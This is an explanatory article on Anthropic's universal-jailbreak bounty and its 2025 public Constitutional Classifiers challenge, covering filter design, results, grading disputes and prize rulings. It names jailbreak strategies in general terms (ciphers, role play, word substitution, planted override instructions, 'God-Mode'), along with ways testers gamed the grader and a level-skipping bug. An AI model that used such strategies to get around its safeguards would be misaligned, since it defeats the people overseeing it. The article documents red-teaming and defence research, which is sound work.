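# Anthropic's universal jailbreak bounties and the 2025 public jailbreak challenge

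## What is a universal jailbreak, and what did Anthropic's 2024 bounty find?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has twice run large contests in which outsiders tried to break the safeguards on one of its models. In August 2024 it offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets a guarded model to answer a whole set of dangerous questions. In February 2025 it opened an improved version of the same defence, a pair of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, to the public for a week. Anthropic reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the private contest and that four entrants got through every level of the public one. Anthropic has since put the defence into commercial use. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) cites both contests as part of the evidence that the defence works.

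### Jailbreaks, red teaming and bounties

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a strategy for writing inputs, that gets the answer anyway. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines the term similarly in its glossary of attacks on machine learning, as an attack by the model's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Methods vary widely, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about a defence against jailbreaks, mentions very long prompts and odd capitalisation among them.

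*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper on the private contest, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. In effect, it gives the attacker a model with no safeguards, while other jailbreaks may get one answer and then fail on the next question. Two well-known universal jailbreaks are "Do Anything Now" and "God-Mode".

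"Vast majority" and "highly detailed" are both matters of degree, so anyone testing for a universal jailbreak has to fix a list of questions and a pass mark. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that treats universality as one of four graded scores, with no single cut-off. The two contests required a yes-or-no judgment, and some of the disagreement about them is over where Anthropic set the threshold.

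Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Software companies have long used bounties to catch bugs they would have missed and to give hackers a reason to report flaws instead of exploiting them. But in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said that many developers' programs specifically excluded jailbreaks, and that every deployed model was known to be "jailbreakable to some extent". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know about the existing channels, including Anthropic's, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media.

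### Why universal jailbreaks in particular

The contests stem from a worry that language models could help people without scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives such a person serious help only if its answers meet three conditions. They have to be reliable, because a non-expert cannot check them. They have to cover nearly every point at which the person gets stuck, and a complicated process has many. They also have to be specific, because general knowledge is easy to find and is not enough to complete a laboratory procedure. A strategy that works on every question meets all three conditions, none of which an isolated leak meets very well.

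In its safeguards report, Anthropic roughly estimates that the most worrying projects would take weeks or months, during which a non-expert would ask the model dozens of questions.

This is an assumption. Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that a non-expert might instead quickly get a usable plan from the model and carry it out alone. It considers this less likely and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. It also accepts that its protection is weaker where a little guidance would be enough. If those cases matter more than Anthropic thinks, a defence could pass a test for universal jailbreaks and still let through dangerous answers.

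### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for which kinds of content the system should allow and which it should block. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A helpful-only model, trained to be helpful but not to refuse, uses the rules to write many sample questions and answers, covering both allowed and blocked content. Anthropic then multiplies the samples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and it adds ordinary harmless text so that the filters learn what not to block. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new data instead of collecting examples by hand.

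This training produces two filters, both language models. The input filter judges the user's prompt. It also blocks attempts to set up a code between user and model, because the output filter might miss a coded answer. The output filter scores the answer as it streams. After every token (a word or a piece of one), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once that estimate crosses a threshold. Anthropic's researchers penalised wrong predictions at every point in a sample answer, so that the filter would learn to recognise a harmful answer from its beginning. As training went on, they shifted from judging each point by its own score to judging it by the highest score so far. This matches actual use, where the system cannot resume an answer it has cut off. The researchers did not expect either filter to be perfect alone and relied on the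 two filters and the model's own training to catch what the others missed. Some gaps remained, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, later replaced the separate filters with one that reads the answer together with the question.

### The offer of 8 August 2024

Anthropic announced the bounty on 8 August 2024. According to its post *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the program would be invite-only, run through the bounty company HackerOne, and give testers early access to a safety system Anthropic had not yet deployed. Rewards went up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak. Applications closed on 16 August, and successful applicants would hear back in the autumn.

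Axios reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. That seems slightly too strong, since Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it already ran an invite-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. The 2024 bounty had a new target, repeatable methods for drawing out a range of bad answers. It would not pay for a one-off slip, such as a model that once printed some credit card details.

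The announcement named two high-risk areas, CBRN and cybersecurity. The test Anthropic later published covered only CBRN, so its results don't measure how well the defence would have resisted hackers seeking help with an attack. The announcement said a jailbreak would count as universal if it got answers to "a defined number of specific harmful questions", but didn't give the number, which turned out to be ten.

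### How the test ran

About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405 people, including six it recruited by other routes, based on their availability, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. It automated part of the selection by using Claude 3 Opus, one of its earlier models, to score applicants' written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. The group included university professors, professional model red-teamers working as contractors, and newcomers. Most had some experience of jailbreaking.

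Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active participants, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

For about two months, these testers tried to get the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten CBRN questions. Anthropic had placed it behind two filters built from the same model. Anthropic chose questions that did not themselves reveal anything dangerous. Testers could use any technique, and the company told them how the system was built.

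An answer passed if it met the half-detail threshold, meaning it scored at least half as high as an average answer from a helpful-only model on a checklist of key points. The reward for a report rose with the number of questions it answered. For most of the program, a tester could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. Sharma and colleagues regard this as generous to the attackers, which is reasonable because a real non-expert would have nobody to mark the answers.

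Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Almost $3,000 of that went to testers for answering a survey about how long they had worked, at $50 a response.

The researchers used the survey to help estimate the total effort. Anthropic's logs recorded when each person sent a query but not how long they spent thinking between queries, so the researchers divided time into blocks of equal length, counted every block in which a tester had sent at least one query, and multiplied the count by the block length. They chose the length that brought the totals closest to the hours that 69 testers had reported in the survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The figure of "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract and the blog post is the lower end of that interval.

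The interval is wide because the usual way of computing it gave ranges that were too narrow when the researchers tried their method on testers whose hours they already had. They had to stretch the interval to nearly the full spread of their simulations before it contained the right total nine times in ten. The researchers acknowledge that people may overstate their hours, which would make the estimate too high. Automated attacks are less of a concern, because leaving out queries sent faster than a person could plausibly type them moved the mean by under 150 hours.

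If the 4,720-hour figure is accurate, active testers spent an average of about 26 hours each, and the payout came to about $20 an hour. This was a serious effort by a fairly large group. The pay was modest for skilled security work, though testers were presumably motivated by the $15,000 reward rather than the average payout.

### What the testers found

The testers filed 113 reports. HackerOne's reviewers marked 17 as not applicable, and Anthropic's researchers set aside nine more that covered attacks in the wrong subject area and two that resubmissions had replaced, leaving 85 for analysis.

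None of the reports contained answers to all ten questions at half detail, though nine contained answers to more than six. At full detail, meaning as detailed as a helpful-only model's answers, no report covered more than five. The researchers also pooled each tester's reports, since a real attacker could switch jailbreaks between questions. Even then, the most successful tester got full-detail answers to only six of the ten.

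How firmly this supports the verdict of "no universal jailbreak" depends on the standard. The support looks solid at full detail, because five out of ten is far from a vast majority. It is weaker at half detail, where the nine best reports each contained answers to seven, eight or nine questions, and nine out of ten might count as a vast majority on a literal reading of the paper's own definition. Anthropic's contest rule required answers to all ten, a stricter reading of "universal" that makes the defender's task easier.

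The full-detail figures may understate what testers could have achieved, because testers earned their money at half detail and had no reason to keep improving an answer after that. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Many of the half-detail passes, however, came from testers who had learned to satisfy the grading checklist with text of little practical use, so those figures probably overstate the harm.

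The questions differed a lot in difficulty. When half the detail was enough for an answer to count, the most resistant question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. A different set of ten questions could have produced a noticeably better or worse result for the defence, and the researchers recommend choosing questions that an actual attacker would need answered.

Testers tried most of the methods known at the time, including long conversations that escalated slowly, role play, encodings, text hidden in images, and harmful tasks broken into innocent-looking parts. Some had other language models help them write attacks. No successful report used the famous ready-made jailbreaks. "God-Mode" and a technique that fills the prompt with many examples both failed here, though they work on models without classifiers even when the request stays openly harmful.

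To measure how much each safeguard contributed, the researchers ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts against different set-ups. The helpful-only model, with no safeguards, gave a passing answer about 16% of the time. Claude's ordinary safety training reduced that only to about 14%. Adding the input filter cut it to 2%, and adding the output filter as well cut it to 0.5%. The helpful-only model refuses nothing, so its low rate is probably because testers had reworded the questions so heavily to get past the filters that the prompts no longer asked for the dangerous information. Even so, the drop from 14% to 0.5% suggests that the filters, rather than the model's training, accounted for most of the resistance.

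One outside tester's report at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how the company had connected the output filter to the rest of the system. After the filter flagged an answer as harmful, the tester could still receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph. The researchers fairly count this as a flaw in the deployment rather than in the classifiers, though an attacker could exploit it all the same. They conclude that a red team should attack both the deployment and the classifiers.

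Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help someone with a real project. They imagine a process of many steps, all of which have to succeed. A step works 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on the best tester's record, they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest, which averages out to a 77% chance per step. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% with an unguarded model to about two in a million. The researchers ran simulations rather than just multiplying averages, and put the typical reduction at about 100,000-fold.

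The direction of that result is believable, but its size is much less so. Small differences per step become very large over 50 steps, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed percentages and on the assumption that steps are independent. In practice, people who fail at a step can ask again. The researchers present the model as an illustration, and it is most useful for explaining why they care about reliability at every step.

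### The refusal rate

The main qualification to these results is that the prototype was unusable in practice. Anthropic had tuned it to resist attacks and accepted however many false alarms resulted. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and was expensive to run.

A filter that refuses close to half of all harmless requests will also stop many harmful ones, including some it has not really recognised as harmful. So the bounty showed that a filter could withstand a couple of hundred motivated people for two months when its designers put no limit on false alarms. This was useful to know because Sellitto had described every deployed model as breakable to some extent. But it left open whether the filters would still resist attack once Anthropic loosened them enough for ordinary customers. The high refusal rate also makes the count of 183 active testers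 less informative. At a rate of 44%, the filter would refuse six or seven of every fifteen harmless messages on average, so three blocks are weak evidence that someone was seriously attacking the system.

Anthropic's researchers had improved the filters by the time they published. They defined many more categories of harmless content, reset the thresholds and rebuilt the filters on a smaller, cheaper model. With rules covering the same CBRN material, the new filters refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, and when the researchers replayed the sample of testers' prompts, fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype. However, the testers had written those prompts to beat the old filters and had not yet had a chance to attack the new ones.

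## How did the eight-level public challenge go, and who was paid?

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to jailbreak an online demo of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. It published the results of the private bounty the day the demo opened. The demo had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader decided whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic wanted to see how well the system worked under real-world conditions and to collect data for improving it before using it in its products. It did not change the classifiers during the week, so everyone faced the same system.

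### The improved classifiers

Alex Robey, who studies jailbreaks at Carnegie Mellon University, took part in the private bounty against the 2024 prototype. He praised the defence but said it often refused basic, harmless questions about biology and chemistry, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article.

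For the new version, Sharma and colleagues wrote a constitution that covered only chemical weapons instead of the whole CBRN field, and built both filters from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The filters guarded the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June one.

The researchers then tested this system with machine-generated attacks, 10,000 by Anthropic's count. To make prompts aimed at ten chemical-weapons questions, they combined published jailbreak techniques, methods that Anthropic's red teamers had found, and text changes such as translation. They threw out any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. This avoided a problem with the private testers' prompts, many of which had probably stopped asking for anything dangerous. They also set aside 5,681 prompts that used techniques missing from the filters' training data.

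The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The 4.4% is more impressive because the pass mark was lower than in the private bounty. An answer needed to cover only a quarter of the topics in a helpful-only model's answer, including at least two harmful ones. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. The researchers also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a filter, with written instructions but no special training. It was less robust, refused more often and cost more.

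The refusal figure is an average over all kinds of conversation. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on questions about chemistry, so chemists and chemistry students would run into the filters more often than most people. The 4.4% may also be slightly too low, because the researchers had set the filters' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible from their own jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms.

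A bigger weakness is that the prompts were fixed, whereas a person can change approach after being blocked. No single text transformation got answers to all ten questions, which the researchers took as a sign that the filters also protect against universal jailbreaks. That inference now looks weak, because human testers found a universal jailbreak of the public demo within a week.

The demo may not have run this exact version. Anthropic described it only as a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded with the new technique. Given the subject matter, it probably used the chemical-weapons filters, but Anthropic's post gives no thresholds or refusal rate for the demo. Stricter thresholds would have made the filters harder to beat but also more likely to block harmless requests, so the week's results may come from a system that refused more often than the one in the paper.

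### From the launch to the first pass

On the first day, nobody beat the system by Anthropic's definition, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, but an interface bug let some people move up levels without jailbreaking anything.

The software developer Simon Willison wrote that day that the goal itself was disappointing, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps in the protection. He also pasted the first question, about safety precautions, into R1, a public model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which answered confidently and added a disclaimer. At least on the first level, then, Anthropic was testing whether its filters could enforce a rule against giving information that was not hard to get elsewhere.

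Other people objected that the challenge offered no money. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all* quoted a user who accused the company of "having the community do your work for you with no reward" to increase its profits. The complaint was reasonable, because Anthropic had paid for the same kind of work only months earlier and planned to use what it learned in a commercial product. Entrants did, however, know the terms and were free not to take part.

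On 5 February, two days into the challenge, Anthropic announced two prizes: $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels, and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It gave no reason for the change, though the criticism may well have been the reason. Both prizes required passing all eight levels, whereas the private bounty had also paid for partial results. Two entrants passed level seven but not level eight, and received nothing.

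Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entries did on the sixth and seventh. Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, announced the first of these on X on 9 February. He wrote that someone had broken through all eight levels after about 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours of collective work, but that "a universal jailbreak has yet to be found" (reproduced in The Decoder, 2025).

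Four days later Anthropic announced that there had been one after all. Either the winning entry arrived in the last day or so, or Anthropic had not finished judging it when Leike posted. The company said on 10 February that it was still confirming results. It published them on 13 February and added the winners' names on 18 February.

### How many people took part

Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* repeats the first two figures. But Anthropic's chart of how many people passed each level also starts at 339, which would mean that every participant passed level one.

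According to a footnote, Anthropic counted only people who had passed at least one question, because it wanted to measure the system against people with some jailbreaking experience. In all, 13,960 users tried the demo in more than 800,000 chats, spending an estimated 10,000 hours or more on it. About 2.4% of them passed at least one level.

It makes sense to leave out casual visitors, who seem to have been most of the total. The people who passed no levels spent roughly half an hour each on average, while the 339 spent about 11 hours. Still, passing level one is an odd test of experience. It excludes a skilled attacker who worked for days on the first question and failed, and it may include a beginner who got lucky. Counting only the 339 makes the defence look weaker, because four successes are about 1.2% of 339 but about 0.03% of 13,960. The larger set of numbers is the better measure of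 the total effort that went into attacking the system.

Leike's figures of 9 February match the final ones for the 339, even though the challenge had not yet closed. Leike may have counted differently, or the later figures may be rounded versions of the same estimate, but the hours are approximate either way.

Mrinank Sharma, who led the research, told MIT Technology Review that Anthropic did not consider the system bulletproof. He thought the effort a jailbreak required was what mattered, since enough effort would deter many people. The total hours spent by all participants are a poor measure of that effort, because most of those hours were spent by people who failed. Anthropic did not report how long the successful entrants worked, but the length of the challenge means that a team of two needed at most about a week to find a universal jailbreak. That is a lot of work for someone who is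 merely curious, but not for someone planning a project that Anthropic expects to take weeks or months.

### The winners and the $55,000

| Entry | Anthropic's verdict | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, as a team | Passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak | $20,000 |
| Valen Tagliabue | First to pass all eight levels, but not with a universal jailbreak | $10,000 |
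| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Passed all eight levels with a borderline-universal jailbreak | Part of an additional $25,000 |
| Andres Aldana | Passed all eight levels, but not with a universal jailbreak | Part of an additional $25,000 |

The announced prizes accounted for $30,000. Anthropic added the other $25,000 for the two entries that passed every level but qualified for neither prize. It did not say in its results how it split the money between them.

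Anthropic called Senft-Grupp's method borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and, on the last one, worked only when the prompt already contained parts of the answer. HackerOne describes Tagliabue's and Aldana's entries as collections of separate jailbreaks. The difference between one method and several may not matter much to someone who just wants the eight answers, provided that each new method doesn't take too long to find.

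The extra money was generous by the contest's rules, but it did not fully resolve the complaint about unpaid work. Spread over the 3,700 hours, $55,000 comes to about $15 an hour, compared with roughly $20 in the private bounty. Over all 10,000 hours, it comes to at most $5.50 an hour. These figures are averages, and everyone outside the four winning entries was paid nothing.

The winners said little publicly about how they did it. HackerOne published a statement from Asanova, who said the challenge had shown the "high return on investment for collaborative efforts" and that testing methods could evolve as models became smarter. Asanova did not describe the attack or say how long it took.

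Anthropic described the most successful strategies in the challenge only in general terms. They were codes and ciphers, role play, harmless words substituted for harmful ones, and instructions planted in the prompt to override the model's own. Yuekang Li, a jailbreak researcher at the University of New South Wales, had predicted the use of codes on the opening day, when he told MIT Technology Review that a sufficiently clever model could communicate in code with a user and easily get past this kind of filter. The input filter had been trained against such codes, but the training evidently did not cover every case.

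### Was the demo easier than a real attack?

Anthropic argues that the demo was easier to beat than a deployed system would be, partly because an automated grader told entrants whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is much slower and harder.

This is a fair point about complete beginners, who can't tell a correct procedure from a plausible one. It is less convincing for the people Anthropic says it is most worried about, who have a basic technical background such as an undergraduate science degree. Some of them could at least recognise a vague or obviously incomplete answer. A real attacker would also know immediately when a filter had cut off an answer, and could use that to keep adjusting the prompt. Unlike a real attacker, entrants had a grader to judge the answers that got through. That probably helped a good deal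 on the later levels, where an entrant might have had several partial answers and no other way to choose between them.

The other reason is that Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the challenge. Anthropic says that in normal operation it could watch for and investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters, and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. No one passed all eight levels until the sixth day, so there would have been time to notice people working their way up.

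A low refusal rate also makes this kind of monitoring more practical. If the filters add only a few refusals per thousand conversations, a user with dozens of blocks stands out. Chemists would stand out too, because their questions trigger false alarms more often, and Anthropic would need some way to tell them from attackers.

But the week-long challenge did not test the measures Anthropic said it could take. It produced no evidence about how quickly the company would notice an attack or whether a patch would stop a slightly altered version. An attacker could also spread the failed attempts over many accounts, and this kind of monitoring would miss an attack that never sets off the filters.

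In other ways, the demo was harder than a real attack. Entrants had a week, while a real attacker can keep going for months. Entrants also needed answers to all eight of Anthropic's questions, including any that were especially well protected, while a real attacker can skip any steps they already know. An attacker who gets a working jailbreak from someone else avoids most of the search, so they would need a grader much less and make fewer failed attempts for Anthropic to notice.

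## How were the answers graded, and what was disputed?

In both contests, a language model graded answers by whether they revealed enough to pass. The private bounty used a scored checklist, which testers learned to exploit. The public challenge used a looser comparison, which at least one well-known entrant thought was unreliable. Other disputes were about the rules, especially how much a jailbreak had to achieve to count.

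### The 2024 checklist

For each of the ten questions in the private bounty, Sharma and colleagues collected five answers from a helpful-only model. They had a language model list the key phrases in each answer, grouped by topic, and then merge the five lists into one rubric, keeping the topics that appeared in most answers. Each topic was worth one point, and a temperature and a duration counted as separate topics even if they belonged to the same step. The rubric left out words from the question, so that nobody could score by restating it. It also left out general knowledge and most safety advice.

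The researchers then scored the helpful-only answers against the merged rubric. Most covered only about two-thirds of it, because an open-ended question has more than one reasonable answer. They set the pass mark at half the average score, rounded up.

Many testers used codes or foreign languages to hide what they were doing, so submissions sometimes had to be decoded before grading. One model read the tester's prompt and wrote instructions for turning the answer back into plain English, and another followed them. Testers also handed in their own decoded versions. The grader then marked each topic as present or absent. It accepted synonyms and counted a key phrase even in the middle of irrelevant text.

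HackerOne's reviewers ran this process on each report. Testers could resubmit once, and before doing so they learned which answers had passed but not the scores. If at least two answers passed, Anthropic retrieved the original exchanges from its own records and graded them again, which would have exposed any answer a tester had made up.

The paper illustrates the grading with one 12-point rubric. Answers from an unguarded ("helpful-only") model averaged 9.2 points, and a submission needed at least half that (4.6), so the passing score was 5. One submission scored exactly 5 by combining the answers to four prompts, two of which added no points. Another scored 8 with a single prompt that never named the dangerous substance. By that score, the answer had 87% of the detail of an average helpful-only answer, but the researchers read it and judged it less useful for causing harm than the score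 implied.

### Did testers beat the filters or the grader?

The 8-point submission used two tricks that the researchers repeatedly found in the highest-scoring reports. The tester replaced the harmful request with a harmless-sounding one about a related process, and asked for a long technical answer. Such an answer earns points because it includes a lot of the same equipment and techniques as an answer to the original request would. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers had mostly exploited the grading rather than really getting around the defence.

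If that is right, the half-detail results make the filters look worse than they were, but the bounty also tested the filters less thoroughly than one would expect from the hours spent. Any time testers spent learning what the grader would accept was time away from trying to get a truly dangerous answer past the filters. An output filter is right to let through a harmless answer about a neighbouring process, but that is little evidence of how well it would block a determined attempt to get a dangerous one.

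The conclusion also depends on Anthropic's own reading of the reports. The researchers describe "many cases" of high-scoring but unhelpful answers and print two examples, but don't give a proportion. They argue that such answers lack the context a person would need to act on them. That seems right for a complete beginner, but someone with a science degree who chose the rewording deliberately might be able to translate at least part of the answer back.

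In its later automated tests, Anthropic added a final step in which a model used the original question, the answer and the rubric score to check whether the answer addressed the question. The researchers found that this reduced the number of harmless answers wrongly marked as harmful. They did not use this step in the bounty, where some of the answers that passed would probably have failed it.

The rubric could also score a workable answer too low, because it measured how closely the answer resembled what an unguarded Claude would usually write, not whether the instructions would work. An unusual but workable method could lose points because most of the five reference answers had used a different one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grading may have scored some answers too high and others too low. They do not estimate how often, so it is hard to say how much a better grader would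 change the published counts.

### The 2025 grader and its errors

For the public challenge, Anthropic had Claude compare each output with one from an internal model without safeguards and decide whether they shared enough details. The company's post gives no numerical pass mark. The research paper describes a similar comparison for screening machine-generated attacks, in which Claude weighed factors such as accuracy, depth and whether the main ideas matched. If the challenge's grader worked the same way, it relied more on Claude's overall judgment than the 2024 checklist did. That would make it harder to beat with stray keywords and harder for entrants to predict.

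Anthropic later reviewed the grader's records and found that it had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on question 4. Anthropic's corrected version used a helpful-only model and extra decoding steps, which suggests that the original grader refused because it was a Claude model trained to avoid this kind of material. Under the corrected version, about 1% of the refused submissions on question 4 would have passed, and 0.26% of submissions across all questions would have had a different outcome.

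These percentages are hard to reconcile. Out of 10,000 submissions, the grader would have refused about 100. Even if all 100 were on question 4, only one would have passed on a rerun, yet about 26 of the 10,000 would have had a different outcome. To account for the other 25, either at least a quarter of the refusals on other questions would have changed, compared with 1% on question 4, or the grader also got some answers wrong that it did grade. Counting every refusal that became an ordinary fail as a different outcome doesn't explain the gap, because the total should then be closer to 100. The figures don't strictly contradict each other, but Anthropic did not explain the gap.

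Most submissions in a contest like this are probably clear failures that any grader would get right, so an error rate of 0.26% is weak evidence that the grader judged passes and near misses accurately. Anthropic did not report the share of those it got wrong, which would be more useful.

Anthropic said that most affected users had run the grader again. It also corrected the errors and regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed question 7 but not question 8. It did not state the result, but the number of full passes stayed at four, so presumably neither had been wrongly failed. Regrading those two was sensible because they were closest to a prize, but it would not have helped anyone who gave up at question 4, where refusals were most common.

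### Pliny and the interface bug

The bug that let people skip levels on the opening day caused the most public argument. VentureBeat reported that it affected Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who wrote the "God-Mode" attack.

Pliny gave a fuller account in *Jailbreaking AGI*, a Latent Space podcast interview published in December 2025. By this account, a modified version of the old "God-Mode" template got through about four levels, and then the page failed to show a new question. Pliny resubmitted the previous answer, the system accepted it, and this repeated until the completion message appeared. Pliny posted a screen recording. Anthropic replied that it had fixed a bug in the interface and that its servers showed no winner, and it invited people to keep trying.

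Anthropic's ruling was clearly correct, because submitting the answer to one question several times does not jailbreak the others. Pliny does not claim to have answered all eight questions. The grader may have worked correctly, since the page could have kept sending it the old question with the old answer.

Pliny objected to being sent back to the first level after the fix and having to find another universal jailbreak for no reward. Pliny asked Anthropic to at least publish the data it was collecting from the community, and refused to take part otherwise, even after the company added prize money. According to Pliny, Anthropic did not release the data.

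This request was harder to grant than Pliny suggested, because the data would have included working attacks on a defence that Anthropic planned to deploy, along with detailed answers about chemical weapons. Pliny accepted that the release could be delayed, and Anthropic could perhaps have published the failed attempts, or the successful ones with the answers removed. Outside researchers could then have checked the grading.

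Pliny also said in the interview that the judge was "very buggy", with many false positives and false negatives. Anthropic's figures don't settle this, because they cover refusals and changes on a rerun, and would not show a mistake the grader repeated. However, Pliny gave no count and was recalling a frustrating day many months later.

The private bounty produced no "God-Mode" success, but the episode suggests that this result should be interpreted with some care. If Pliny's account is accurate, an adapted version of that attack beat about half the levels of the newer system within a day.

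### What counted as one jailbreak

Four entries passed every level, and Anthropic ruled that only one of them had used a universal jailbreak. VentureBeat's report from the opening day already described the task as beating all eight levels with one jailbreak, which contradicts a Latent Space host's suggestion that this requirement looked like a rule change partway through. Jan Leike was applying the original rule when he wrote, in a post The Decoder reproduced, that someone had passed every level without a universal jailbreak.

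Pliny raised a better objection in reply to the host, that it isn't obvious what "one jailbreak" means. The prompt has to change from level to level because the question changes, and an attack may run over several turns, with the attacker responding to what the model writes. With enough adjustment, a method becomes a new method, and Anthropic published no measure of how much adjustment was allowed.

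The entry it called borderline needed parts of the last answer in the prompt, and there are two good reasons to mark it down for that. A non-expert would not have those parts to include. The grader also looked for details that matched an unguarded model's answer, so a model could earn credit partly by repeating what the attacker had supplied.

Still, the ruling was strict in one respect, because the paper's definition of a universal jailbreak requires success on the vast majority of questions, and seven out of eight might well qualify. If so, the trouble with the last question should not have mattered, and the case against the entry would rest on the changes it needed elsewhere. Anthropic was also judging a test of its own product, and it mattered whether it reported one universal jailbreak or two. There is no sign that it ruled in bad faith, and it described the borderline case openly. An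 outside judge with a written standard would have made the result easier to trust.

### Do partial jailbreaks matter?

Simon Willison had objected on the opening day that partial jailbreaks matter too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing the safeguards of leading AI companies, Xander Davies contrasts a universal jailbreak with a one-off case in which a model writes something toxic. That distinction is sensible, but it leaves out the cases between the two that Willison had in mind, such as a method that gets a model to answer six questions out of ten.

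Anthropic's 50-step model is the closest thing to an argument about these middle cases. Its attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest, for an average success rate of 77% per step, against 95% with an unguarded model. Multiplying those averages over 50 steps gives a roughly 36,000-fold reduction in the chance of overall success. Sharma and colleagues simulated many attackers and report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold, to the nearest power of ten. An attacker with exactly 20 half-detailed steps is about 380,000 times less likely to succeed than one with an unguarded model. The 36,000-fold figure is lower because a few lucky attackers get fewer half-detailed steps, which raises the average chance of success.

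The model treats the steps as independent and equally difficult, and it leaves out any chance to recover from an error. The researchers think they otherwise favored the attacker, because their best tester had feedback from the grader and the model assumes that every remaining step gets at least a half-detailed answer. If many half-detailed answers were just strings of keywords, the assumed 50% chance of completing a step with such an answer is too high.

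Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each of them matters.

| Assumptions | Chance with an unguarded model | Chance with the filters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 7.7% | 0.0002% | About 36,000-fold |
| The attacker needs the model for only 10 steps | 60% | 7.3% | About 8-fold |
| Half-detailed answers work 80% of the time | 7.7% | 0.29% | About 26-fold |
| The attacker gets full detail on 90% of steps | 7.7% | 0.68% | About 11-fold |
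| The attacker can try each failed step twice more | 99% | 7.7% | About 13-fold |

An attacker who faces the filters but can retry any failed step twice does as well as one who faces no filters but gets only one attempt at each step. This requires that the attacker notice and survive each failure, and that each retry have a fresh chance of working. Those conditions won't always hold in dangerous chemistry, where a failed step may use up scarce materials or injure someone. But assuming that nobody ever gets a second attempt is at least as unrealistic.

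The number of steps matters just as much. Someone who already knows how to do 40 of the steps, or can find them in a textbook, loses much less.

So the model supports Anthropic's view that a jailbreak which often gives incomplete answers is much less useful than one which never does, at least for long projects in which the attacker needs help throughout. But partial success still matters, because in the model a jailbreak that gets full detail on nine questions out of ten removes most of the protection, even though the contest rules would not have counted it as universal. Willison's objection therefore seems right about jailbreaks that come close, and weaker for those that answer only two or three questions. Reporting the full spread of scores, as the paper did for the private bounty, addresses his objection better than a yes-or-no verdict.

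The distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks mattered outside the contests in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the statement quoted on Willison's blog, Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak, which it described as narrow and non-universal. The method was essentially to ask the model to fix the flaws in a piece of software. Willison, who had wanted partial jailbreaks taken more seriously in 2025, thought the government's reaction absurd because fixing flaws is ordinary defensive work. The case also shows a limit of the 50-step argument, since an attacker may need only one serious software flaw, and a jailbreak that finds it does not have to work on anything else.

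## Did the defence do better in later bounties?

The defence probably did better in later bounties. Testers found fewer serious jailbreaks per query against Anthropic's redesigned filters than against the original pair, and the final design also took much less compute to run. But the bounties are weaker evidence of improvement than they first appear, because the counts are small and Anthropic changed the questions, the payments and the guarded model between rounds.

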